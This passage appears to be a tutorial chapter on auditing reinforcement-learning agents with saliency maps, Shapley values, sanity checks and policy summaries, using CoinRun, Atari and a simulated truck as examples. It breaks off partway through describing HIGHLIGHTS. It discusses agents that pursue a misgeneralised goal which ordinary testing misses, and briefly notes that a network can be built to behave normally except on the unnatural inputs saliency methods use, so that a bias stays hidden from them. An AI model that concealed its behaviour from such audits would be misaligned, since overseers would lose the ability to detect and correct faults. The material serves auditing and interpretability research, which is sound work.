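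The faster agent learned to cross quickly despite the crashes because its reward favored speed. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, the 10 points for crossing are worth about 4.4 after 15.8 seconds and 2.9 after 24.0 seconds. Even after accounting for collisions, the fast policy has an expected return of roughly 3.4, compared with 2.9 for the slow one. More training data would not have made the agent slow down. A threshold on aleatoric uncertainty could have, but only because the reward included a penalty for collisions. Without that penalty, a crash would only have meant missing the reward for crossing, and the agent's estimates would have understated the danger.

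An agent with the wrong goal is even harder to catch. Every member of an ensemble trained on the original CoinRun levels could earn the full reward by running right, so nothing in the training data would make them disagree about running right. If moving the coin did raise their uncertainty, that would show only that the level was unusual, not that the agent was ignoring the coin. To find that out, an auditor has to examine which parts of the image the agent's actions depend on.

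## Which parts of the input drove an action?

A saliency map scores each part of an agent's input by its effect on one of the network's outputs. To audit the CoinRun agent, an auditor would compare the coin's score with that of the wall at the end of the level. The actor and the critic would need separate maps because they responded differently to that wall. Most saliency methods change part of the input and measure how much an output changes. They differ in what they change and which output they measure, and either choice can reverse the result.

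### Gradients

The fastest method uses the gradient, also called the Jacobian, which is the change in an output per tiny change in an input. For a Q-value, the saliency of input i is

|∂Q(s, a) / ∂sᵢ|

One backward pass through the network scores every pixel, but it requires access to the weights.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew such maps for a network that calculates the state's value and each action's advantage separately, then adds them to get Q-values. An action's advantage here means how much better it is than the average action. In the racing game Enduro, the state's value depended most on the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The best action's advantage depended on the image mainly when a car was directly ahead. A developer could therefore get two quite different maps of the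 same frame, depending on which of the two quantities they examined.

Gradients can miss a decisive input because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the truck's Q-value for overtaking is 9 whenever the gap in the next lane is longer than 30 metres, and 2 otherwise. At 50 metres the gradient with respect to the gap is zero, even though shrinking the gap to 30 metres or less would reduce the Q-value to 2.

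### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that following a gradient usually leads to images that could never occur in the game. They blur a small patch instead:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

I is the current frame and B is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask whose values are near 1 around the chosen pixel and fade towards 0 further away, and ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel. In the game Pong, blurring a patch that contains the ball makes the ball's position less certain without removing the ball.

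The program then runs the policy on both frames and calculates

S = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

where z is the list of the actor's logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Replacing z with the critic's value gives a second map. Blurring around every fifth pixel in each direction covers an 80-by-80 frame in 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400.

The formula sums the changes in all the logits, so it explains the whole set of action scores rather than the chosen action. It can be large even when the policy hasn't changed. If a blur raises each of three logits by 1, S is 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities.

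Their Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. As the agent lined up this shot, the maps highlighted its paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works only because this opponent is completely predictable. But they blurred only the latest frame, and the agent had a memory, so the ball may have scored low because the network could infer its position from earlier frames. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) recommends treating such conclusions as hypotheses to test.

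### Hiding whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, found pixel maps too vague to show why a Ms. Pac-Man agent turned right. Their method paints over one object at a time with the background colour and measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

An object raises the value of the action if its w is positive and lowers it if w is negative. Computing w takes at most two runs of the network per object, far less computation than blurring hundreds of patches.

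The program also has to find the objects, which it does by sliding small template pictures across the screen. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made these templates by hand. An object without a template gets no score. If an auditor of the CoinRun agent made templates for the coin, the enemies and the obstacles, but not for the wall at the end, the map would leave out the object that mattered most.

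### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) argues that these scores mark too much of the input as important. In one of its chess examples, White's best move is to trap Black's rook and queen with a bishop. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but both the blur-style scores and the object score mark it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays.

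Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values into relative scores with the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum covers all available actions b. For the chosen action â, it then calculates how far this share falls when a feature is hidden, which turns s into s′:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Next it leaves out the chosen action and applies the softmax to the remaining ones, before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how much these remaining shares differ:

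D = Σ P₋(s′, a) ln[P₋(s′, a) / P₋(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

P₋ stands for the shares without the chosen action. K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative shares and falls towards 0 as the shares change. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the example of the truck behind a slow car, the Q-values were 9 for overtaking, 8 for keeping the lane and 6 for braking. The softmax gives overtaking a share of 0.71. Suppose a fast car further ahead in the next lane indicates that the lane is moving well. Hiding that car lowers the Q-value of overtaking to 8 and its share to 0.47, so Δp is 0.24. The other two Q-values don't change, so K is 1, and the score is 2 × 0.24 / 1.24, or about 0.38.

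The table adds three objects, each hidden separately. The squared change is Greydanus and colleagues' formula applied to the Q-values instead of logits.

| Hidden object | New Q-values (overtake, keep lane, brake) | Object score w | Squared change, all actions | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast car in the next lane | 8, 8, 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| "End of roadworks" sign | 7, 6, 4 | 2 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
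| Slow car ahead | 9, 10, 7 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Lorry close behind | 9, 8, 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The slow car is the reason for overtaking, since without it the truck would do better to stay in its lane. SARFA ranks the car first, but the car's object score is zero because hiding it doesn't change the Q-value of overtaking. Both older scores rank the road sign first, although the sign affects all three actions equally and so gives no reason to prefer any of them.

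Hiding the lorry makes braking as good as overtaking, which changes the relative shares of the other two actions. This cuts K from 1 to 0.5 and lowers the lorry's score from 0.44 to 0.36. Puri and colleagues want this reduction because they regard such features as irrelevant to the chosen action. But someone who asks why the truck didn't brake would want to know about the lorry.

SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best action unchanged in every state, but it raises the fast car's score from 0.38 to 0.67. Scores can also be too low when Q-values are close together. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of only 0.04 between the best and second-best actions, compared with an average state value of about 15. With two actions 0.04 apart, the softmax gives shares of 51% and 49%, so a feature could score close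 to zero even if hiding it reversed the agent's choice.

Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated the marked pieces from the others with an AUC of 0.92, and the harmonic mean of Δp and K did better than either alone or other ways of combining them. This test measures agreement with human experts, which an explanation could achieve without describing what the program computes. The researchers separately tested whether the maps help players solve puzzles.

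In chess, SARFA measures a piece's importance by removing it, so it can't show that an empty square matters. Some removals also produce illegal positions, such as a board without a king. And because SARFA hides one feature at a time, it can miss features that have the same effect. If two cars block the next lane and either would be enough to keep a truck from overtaking, hiding one changes nothing, so both score zero.

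### Attention inside the network

Some networks produce a kind of saliency map as they run. An attention layer gives each region of the image a weight and passes on the weighted sum of the regions' features:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …

Region i has features hᵢ and weight αᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If the region with the slow car has a weight of 0.7, it dominates the input to the later layers. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) compares attention maps from Atari agents with blur-based maps of the actor and critic to see whether the two kinds of map highlight the same things.

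Attention weights don't explain any particular output. In a DQN with an attention layer, the same weights feed the Q-values of all actions, so they can't show whether the slow car counted for or against overtaking. A region can also have a large weight but little effect if the later layers don't use its features. Since attention is part of the network's design, an auditor can't add it to a finished policy without retraining.

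Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "attention" more loosely to mean saliency scores summed over an object such as the ball or the paddle. They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. They average the results over the same 50 inputs throughout training, so any change in the scores must come from the weights. A developer can use these scores to see when an agent starts to depend on something it shouldn't.

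### What to put in place of a hidden input

A network always needs a complete input, so hiding a feature means replacing its value with another. Suppose the truck's network receives the distance to the car ahead, currently 40 metres, and gives keeping the lane a Q-value of 8. Setting the distance to 0 would represent an imminent collision and might lower the Q-value to −10. Setting it to 200 metres, the range of the sensors, would represent an empty lane and might raise the Q-value to 10. Using the average distance from training, say 45 metres, would leave it at about 8. The object formula would then give this one input a score of 18, −2 or 0, depending on the replacement.

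Images have the same problem. Greydanus and colleagues used blurring because a grey square adds edges and colour. In most Atari games, a black square effectively erases what it covers because the background is nearly black.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) measured how much the values that replace covered pixels matter. The test covers a whole frame with either black or random pixel values, then uncovers the pixels in order of saliency, starting with the most salient. If the map has found the right pixels, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a high score. The table gives the average scores on Ms. Pac-Man for maps made by covering square patches.

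| Map | Test with black pixels | Test with random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Made with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made with grey patches | about as low as a random map | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version did well on one test and no better than a random map on the other. Maps made by blurring also did well only on the test with random pixels, so blurring doesn't avoid the problem. Huber and colleagues conclude that such maps measure how sensitive an agent is to one type of change, and that researchers have to decide which changes are meaningful for their application.

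The choice of output also mattered. SARFA was usually best at finding the pixels that affected the chosen action's advantage when both the map and the test replaced pixels with black. Simple black patches were much better than SARFA for the full Q-value, which also includes how good the state is. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the score display, while every other method regularly did. The score is a good indication of how the game is going but is little help in choosing which way to turn.

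### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley's formula from 1953 divides the result of a joint effort among the players who contributed to it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply it to agents by treating the features of a state as the players. If v(C) is the output when the agent knows only the features in the set C, the credit for feature i is

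φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum covers every set C of features that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. It equals the average change in the output when feature i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

Now the two cars blocking the next lane get credit. Suppose the truck keeps its lane with probability 1 if it has information about at least one of them, and 0.2 if it has information about neither. Whichever car is added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the other adds nothing. Each car is added first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.4.

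Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total change in the output. Features that always contribute equally must get equal credit, and features that never contribute must get none. Finally, if an agent follows one policy 70% of the time and another 30%, each feature's credit must be the same 70/30 weighted average of its credits under the two policies. These conditions determine the credits for a given v, but not which output v should measure or how to hide a feature.

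### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three outputs that v could measure. Behaviour is the probability of an action. Outcome is the return the agent gets when it has to act in this state without the hidden features. Prediction is an estimate of the return, such as a critic's, made without those features while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

They illustrate these with a vehicle that follows road signs giving the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. Each move gives a reward of −1 and arrival gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to the destination by equally long routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip.

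The direction and the distance get equal credit in each case. The table shows the credit for each.

| What v measures | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: return received | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the sign, the vehicle would turn each way half the time. The sign therefore raises the probability of the chosen turn by 0.5 at both junctions, and this increase is divided between the sign's two features. At the first junction, this does not change the return. At the second, a random turn would bring 9 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 4, so the sign adds 5 to the expected return. For prediction, the baseline is the average value of the two junctions, 8.5. The first sign lowers the estimate to 8 and the second raises it to 9.

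An auditor who examines only a critic can explain its predictions, but that explanation may give no credit to any input, even where the agent's choice matters most. Beechey and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw. In one position, the agent has to block a row or lose. The outcome explanation gives most credit to the opponent's two marks in that row, while the prediction explanation gives every square zero because the expected return is the same in every position the agent reaches. A gradient or blur map of an accurate critic could be just as uninformative.

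### Features that go together

In this example, the distance would get half the credit even if the vehicle followed the arrow and ignored the distance. This happens because Beechey and colleagues use the conditional method, which fills in hidden features from states that the agent visits and that match the known features. If the known distance is 10 miles, the only matching sign has an arrow to the right, so the distance alone is enough to predict the turn.

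The marginal method draws the hidden features from all visited states, including those that don't match the known features. It would combine the 10-mile distance with a right arrow half the time and a left arrow otherwise. A vehicle that follows only the arrow would turn right in half of these cases, as it would with no information, so the distance would get no credit and the arrow would get the full 0.5.

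Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method because the marginal one can create states that never occur, such as a 10-mile sign with a left arrow. A network's output for such a state may be meaningless. They also argue that networks usually make some use of every input, so the marginal method's advantage of giving exactly zero to unused inputs matters less.

The impossible states can help an auditor find a wrong goal. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always next to the wall, so the position of either one reveals the other. If these positions were two features, the conditional method would give them equal credit for every action, even if the network ignored the coin. The marginal method would put the coin in places where it never appeared in training, as the researchers did when they exposed the fault. It therefore shows which inputs the network uses, provided the network's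 outputs for strange combinations are meaningful, whereas the conditional method shows which information predicts the agent's actions.

### The cost of exact answers

With n features, v has to cover 2ⁿ sets, which is about 65,000 for 16 features and 69 billion for 36. With the conditional method, each v is also an average over states. Explaining outcomes takes even more computation, because it requires estimating the return of a slightly different policy for each combination of a state and a set of features. Beechey and colleagues describe Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit of exact calculation. Treating each pixel of an 80-by-80 Atari frame as a feature would take far too much computation.

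Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train networks to estimate v and the features' credits. To explain behaviour, the first network receives a state with randomly chosen features masked out and predicts the policy's action probabilities. States that differ only in their masked features give it the same input, so its most accurate prediction is the average of the policy's probabilities over those states, which is v for the conditional method. A second network is trained to output credits that add up to the change in v for each set of features. After training, it gives the credits for all features in a single run.

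The researchers checked this against exact values on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. For outcomes, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error below 0.1. An error of 0.1 would be large compared with the credits of 0.25 in the road-sign example.

They also tried versions of the game with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which had at least 280 billion states. Training settled after about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second, with no clear increase as the game grew. But nobody can calculate the exact credits for games this large, and the second network's training error measures only how closely it matches the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. A variant that replaces the first network with randomly sampled states avoids this source of error, and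 it halved the training time in the small game.

The estimates also go out of date when the policy changes. In a test where the explanation networks trained alongside the agent, their errors jumped whenever the policy improved quickly, unless the networks were updated at least ten times for each update of the agent. An auditor who receives a policy with such an explainer should therefore check that the developer trained the explainer on the final version of the policy.

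## Do saliency maps show what the agent relies on?

Checking whether a saliency map is right requires independent evidence of what the agent relies on. Some researchers have planted a fault in an agent and checked whether the maps reveal it. Others have changed the game or the network and observed the effects.

### A planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games to encode the move a strong expert agent would most likely make. One group of agents learned from these frames by imitating the expert, not from rewards. A control group trained the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so these agents had to learn from the game itself. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The blur-based maps showed a clear difference between the groups in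 all three games.

The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. They asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

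The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Without the maps, 67.7% of the students said that the hint-using agent relied mainly on the ball, while with the maps, the same percentage said that it relied mainly on the hint pixels.

This is good evidence that a map can expose a fault that normal play hides, but the test was easy. The hints sat in a part of the frame where nothing else happened, whereas the coin in CoinRun was right next to the wall the agent was really heading for. Every student also saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. And 13 of the 31 still didn't pick the control agent.

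### Forty-six claims, three tests

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited gradient, blur, object or attention saliency maps, and found 46 claims about Atari agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated salient areas as the agent's focus. Forty also explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

In one of those three cases, maps had suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a route from training. The agent repeated its old moves and didn't eat the pellet. Other claims were hard to test. For example, one paper said that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it isn't clear what observation could disprove that.

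Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own. They used Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object, and trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic method. For each claim they drew gradient, blur and object maps.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces behind it and scores quickly. The maps were bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim for it. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the saliency weakened when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well didn't restore the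 pattern. The saliency therefore depended heavily on location. The researchers didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, so it might still have aimed at tunnels on the left.

The second claim came from Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the agent has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could have learned to use the score as a marker of how far it had got and which way to turn next. The researchers altered the display in four ways:

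- They kept it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.
- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The paper's text describes all but one of the correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix shows that three of the four were significant. The tests appear to treat about 1,000 consecutive moments of play as independent, which they aren't, so the size of the correlations is a better guide than their significance.

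The map correctly indicated that the score mattered, since the agent did worse when the display was wrong. But the agent lost quite different amounts of reward in cases where the maps were nearly identical, so a developer couldn't have worked out from them how the agent used the score or how much harm a faulty display would do.

The third claim came from the researchers' observation that enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the agent, as if it had learned to spot them and keep away. In 1,000 frames of normal play, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were close to zero, between −0.063 and 0.039. The blur maps better illustrate how relying on recordings can mislead. In normal play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were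 near, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed this pattern clearly, with a correlation of −0.126.

### Changing pixels and changing the game

These tests rest on an argument about what a saliency map can establish. Claims about "tunnels" or "nearby enemies" are about the state of the game, which includes positions, speeds and scores. The game draws this state as pixels for the network, but saliency methods alter only the pixels, often creating images that could never occur in the game.

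Several concepts can also fit the same pixels. Suppose hiding the slow car ahead of the truck stops the truck from overtaking. The agent may have learned to overtake slow vehicles, or to pull out behind any vehicle within 40 metres. Hiding the car has the same effect in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor has to keep the car at the same distance and increase its speed.

Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend changes to the game that preserve the concept in question. A mirror image of the Breakout wall, for example, still contains a tunnel. They warn against "fat-hand" changes, such as moving the agent to a completely new position, which alter the concept along with everything else.

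Their evidence is limited to two games and one training algorithm, and they call their choice of agent arbitrary. The Breakout test also rests on the debatable assumption that a tunnel should be equally salient wherever it is. A tunnel far from the ball may have little effect on the next move even if the agent aims at tunnels. The results are strong evidence against inferring an agent's strategy from a saliency map, but weaker evidence that the maps marked the wrong pixels.

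### Scrambling the weights

A more basic check is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and drawing the map again. If the map stays the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. For example, if a network outputs 3x₁ + x₂, its gradient map gives the first input a score of 3 and the second a score of 1. If random weights change the output to 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, the scores become 0.5 and 2, so the map now ranks the second input higher.

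Some popular saliency methods failed to show what the model relies on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, gives the example of guided backpropagation, which changes the rules for calculating gradients. Its maps did not depend on the model's weights or the training data.

Huber and colleagues ran this check on DQN agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. They randomised the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and compared five saliency methods that alter the input. Most of the maps changed as they should. The most important exception was Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer most directly influences the agent's choice.

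The problem was the formula, not the blurring. Using black circles instead of blur made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the weights. Some algebra suggests why. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and the output layer has m actions and independent random weights with mean zero and variance σ², the expected score is

E[½‖WΔh‖²] = ½mσ²‖Δh‖²

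The sum of the changes in all the actions depends on how much the hidden layer changed, but not on which actions the change favours. Saliency maps based on this sum can therefore look similar for a trained output layer and a random one.

A method can pass the check even if its maps are inaccurate. For example, a method that drew a new random picture every time would pass. Huber and colleagues therefore use the check only to find methods that don't work at all.

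Failing the sanity check isn't always conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the images used. They built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the ordinary gradient. Both methods produced maps that highlighted the object that mattered and differed from those of a random network.

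Tests that hide or reveal pixels in order of saliency are sensitive to their design too, as Huber and colleagues' results with black and random pixels showed. In one version of their test, random maps did slightly better than all five methods on two of the four games, until they changed the replacement values used to draw the maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that the size of the altered regions also matters.

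### Connect Four with hidden colours

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the question of replacement values by training a Connect Four agent to cope with missing information. In Connect Four, two players drop coloured pieces into a grid, and the first to get four in a row wins. During training, the program hid the colours of up to half the pieces at random but still showed which squares were occupied. Hiding a colour after training therefore gave the agent a kind of input it had already seen.

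Saliency maps for this game can also be checked against a known answer. The test used 500 positions in which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The three pieces already in the line that this move would complete are presumably the reason for it, so a good map should rank them highest. Estimated Shapley values put at least two of these pieces in the top three in at least 75% of the positions. Several faster methods, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation, did much better.

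The Shapley estimates may have been less accurate because they depend partly on positions with very little information. When most of the colours were hidden, the agent's output became close to random in many positions. Including these cases made the estimates worse, even though the agent had trained on them in one version of the experiment. Training an agent on incomplete inputs is therefore not enough if the training doesn't reward sensible responses to them.

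The researchers also held a tournament between saliency methods. On each turn, a method explained the move the agent would make if it could see every colour. The agent then moved after seeing only the half of the colours the method had ranked highest. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games. Guided backpropagation was again among the best, along with DeepShap (a fast approximation of Shapley values) and a method that searches for a small set of pieces sufficient to keep the agent's move the same.

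That search method often picked pieces that led the agent to the right move for a reason other than the winning line. This shows a weakness of the tournament, since a method can win games by conveying the agent's decision without identifying the reasons for it.

Guided backpropagation did well here despite failing the original randomisation check, so a method's results on one kind of network don't reliably predict its results on another. An auditor should run the checks on the agent being audited.

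Wäldchen and colleagues also note that a developer could deliberately hide a bias from saliency maps by building a network that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but differently on the unnatural ones that saliency methods create. Other researchers have demonstrated this against gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and several other methods. It's harder to hide a fault from a test that uses situations the game can produce, because the agent would have to behave differently in the game itself.

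### Editing the network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used saliency to decide where to intervene. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and examined a middle hidden layer. They grouped the layer's activity into features, such as one that responded to buzzsaws and another to coins, and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's value estimate.

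The saliency maps suggested why the critic made particular errors. At one point its estimated chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

To test the features, the researchers edited the weights. If a feature corresponds to a direction v in the hidden layer, multiplying the next layer's weights by

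P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes that direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the buzzsaw feature really detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them more often but otherwise play as before. The table shows the share of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
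| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a bright patch on a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then caused it.

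The explanation was still incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit raised the failure rate by only about two fifths as much, so the network also detected buzzsaws in ways the maps hadn't identified.

These edits also didn't test what goal the agent was pursuing. The maps showed coins raising the critic's value, but this doesn't establish that the agent was pursuing the coin because, as Hilton and colleagues point out, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If reaching the end should add 2% to the critic's estimate, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and get about the same result. Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out what their CoinRun agent was pursuing.

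The method also worked less well on agents with narrow training. Two researchers judged whether the features made sense, and on average they said yes for 84% of features in agents trained on 100,000 levels but only 20% in agents trained on 100. The agents trained on 100 levels completed just 62–64% of new levels, so the maps were hardest to understand for the agents that most needed checking. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that varied training produces understandable features "highly unproven".

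### Saliency over the course of training

Beylier and colleagues respond to Atrey and colleagues' criticisms. They follow each object's saliency through training, and they also compare agents under controlled conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods, and test their conclusions on the agents' behaviour.

In Breakout, they compared ten agents from each of four algorithms. Early in training, all of them shifted their saliency from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their results improved much. Later they diverged. DQN and QR-DQN, a distributional version of DQN, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

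Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal

where r is the average game score. A value of 0 means no loss and −1 means that the agent scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN fell close to −1, while A2C and PPO stayed near 0. Changing the colour of the wall and the score display, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, at around 400 points, so there was a hint of this weakness in the saliency but not in the score. The difference in saliency between the algorithms also appeared with three other saliency methods. The colour test covered only one game, though, and four algorithms are too few to establish that high saliency generally predicts this sort of failure.

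A second experiment added a worthless extra ball to Pong. Trained agents' saliency maps still assigned it some saliency, and when the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the worthless one. Across versions of the game, agents most often hit the ball with more saliency. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preferences.

The third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and the agents relied more on the arm's sensed position than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres. The saliency of the buttons rose. This fits the suspicion, but a more direct test would have been to move the buttons for the original agents and see whether they missed.

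The approach also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide relationships such as distance and speed, which a driving agent often needs most.

### From a map to a test

Atrey and colleagues suggest stating each claim in a standard form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, which results in a certain behaviour. Suppose a map of the truck's policy highlights the car ahead whenever the truck pulls out. An auditor could turn this observation into a test as follows.

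1. Check the map itself. It should explain the output that selects the action, and it should change when the weights are random. Draw it for many states, with at least two methods or replacement values.
2. Write down the claim and a rival explanation. The claim might be that the car ahead is salient because the truck has learned to recognise slow vehicles, and so it overtakes them. The rival is that the truck pulls out behind any vehicle within 40 metres.
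3. Find a situation in which the two predict different actions. Here, the auditor could put the car 30 metres ahead and have it drive at the truck's top speed. A truck that recognises slow vehicles should stay in its lane, while the rival rule would make it pull out. Decide before the test which result would refute the claim.
4. Make the change in the simulator, not in the network's input. Without a simulator, the auditor can edit recorded inputs, but must check that the results could really occur. If the agent has a memory, use a fresh episode for each change, because earlier changes could affect its later actions.
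5. Count what the truck does, and don't rely on a new map. With 100 separate episodes, the standard error of a percentage is at most 5 points. If the truck pulls out behind slow cars in 80 episodes and behind fast ones in 75, it isn't responding much to speed, and the claim is wrong.
6. Change something that the map marks as unimportant, such as the position of a car far behind in another lane. If the truck's behaviour changes anyway, the map has missed something. Any input that would be dangerous for the truck to ignore or misuse needs its own test, however faint it is on the map.

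## How can a whole policy be summarised for a person?

An auditor who has to approve the truck needs a broader view than a saliency map, which covers one decision, or a test built from it, which settles one claim. Watching the truck drive won't provide that view, because at one decision per second it makes about 600,000 decisions in a week on the road, and most of them hardly matter. A policy summary condenses the policy's behaviour into something a person can take in within minutes, such as a few video clips or a short list of rules. The summary's designer has to decide what to leave out, and an auditor who relies on the summary will miss any fault in the omitted part.

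### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose clips according to how much depends on the agent's action. Their algorithm scores the importance of each state as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the example of the truck behind a slow car, the Q-values were 9 for overtaking, 8 for keeping the lane and 6 for braking, so the importance of the state is I(s) = 9 − 6 = 3. If all three actions were worth about 8, the importance would be close to 0.

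The algorithm works as follows, with the settings that Amir and Amir used for the game Ms. Pac-Man.

1. Run the trained agent through 50 games, always keeping the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
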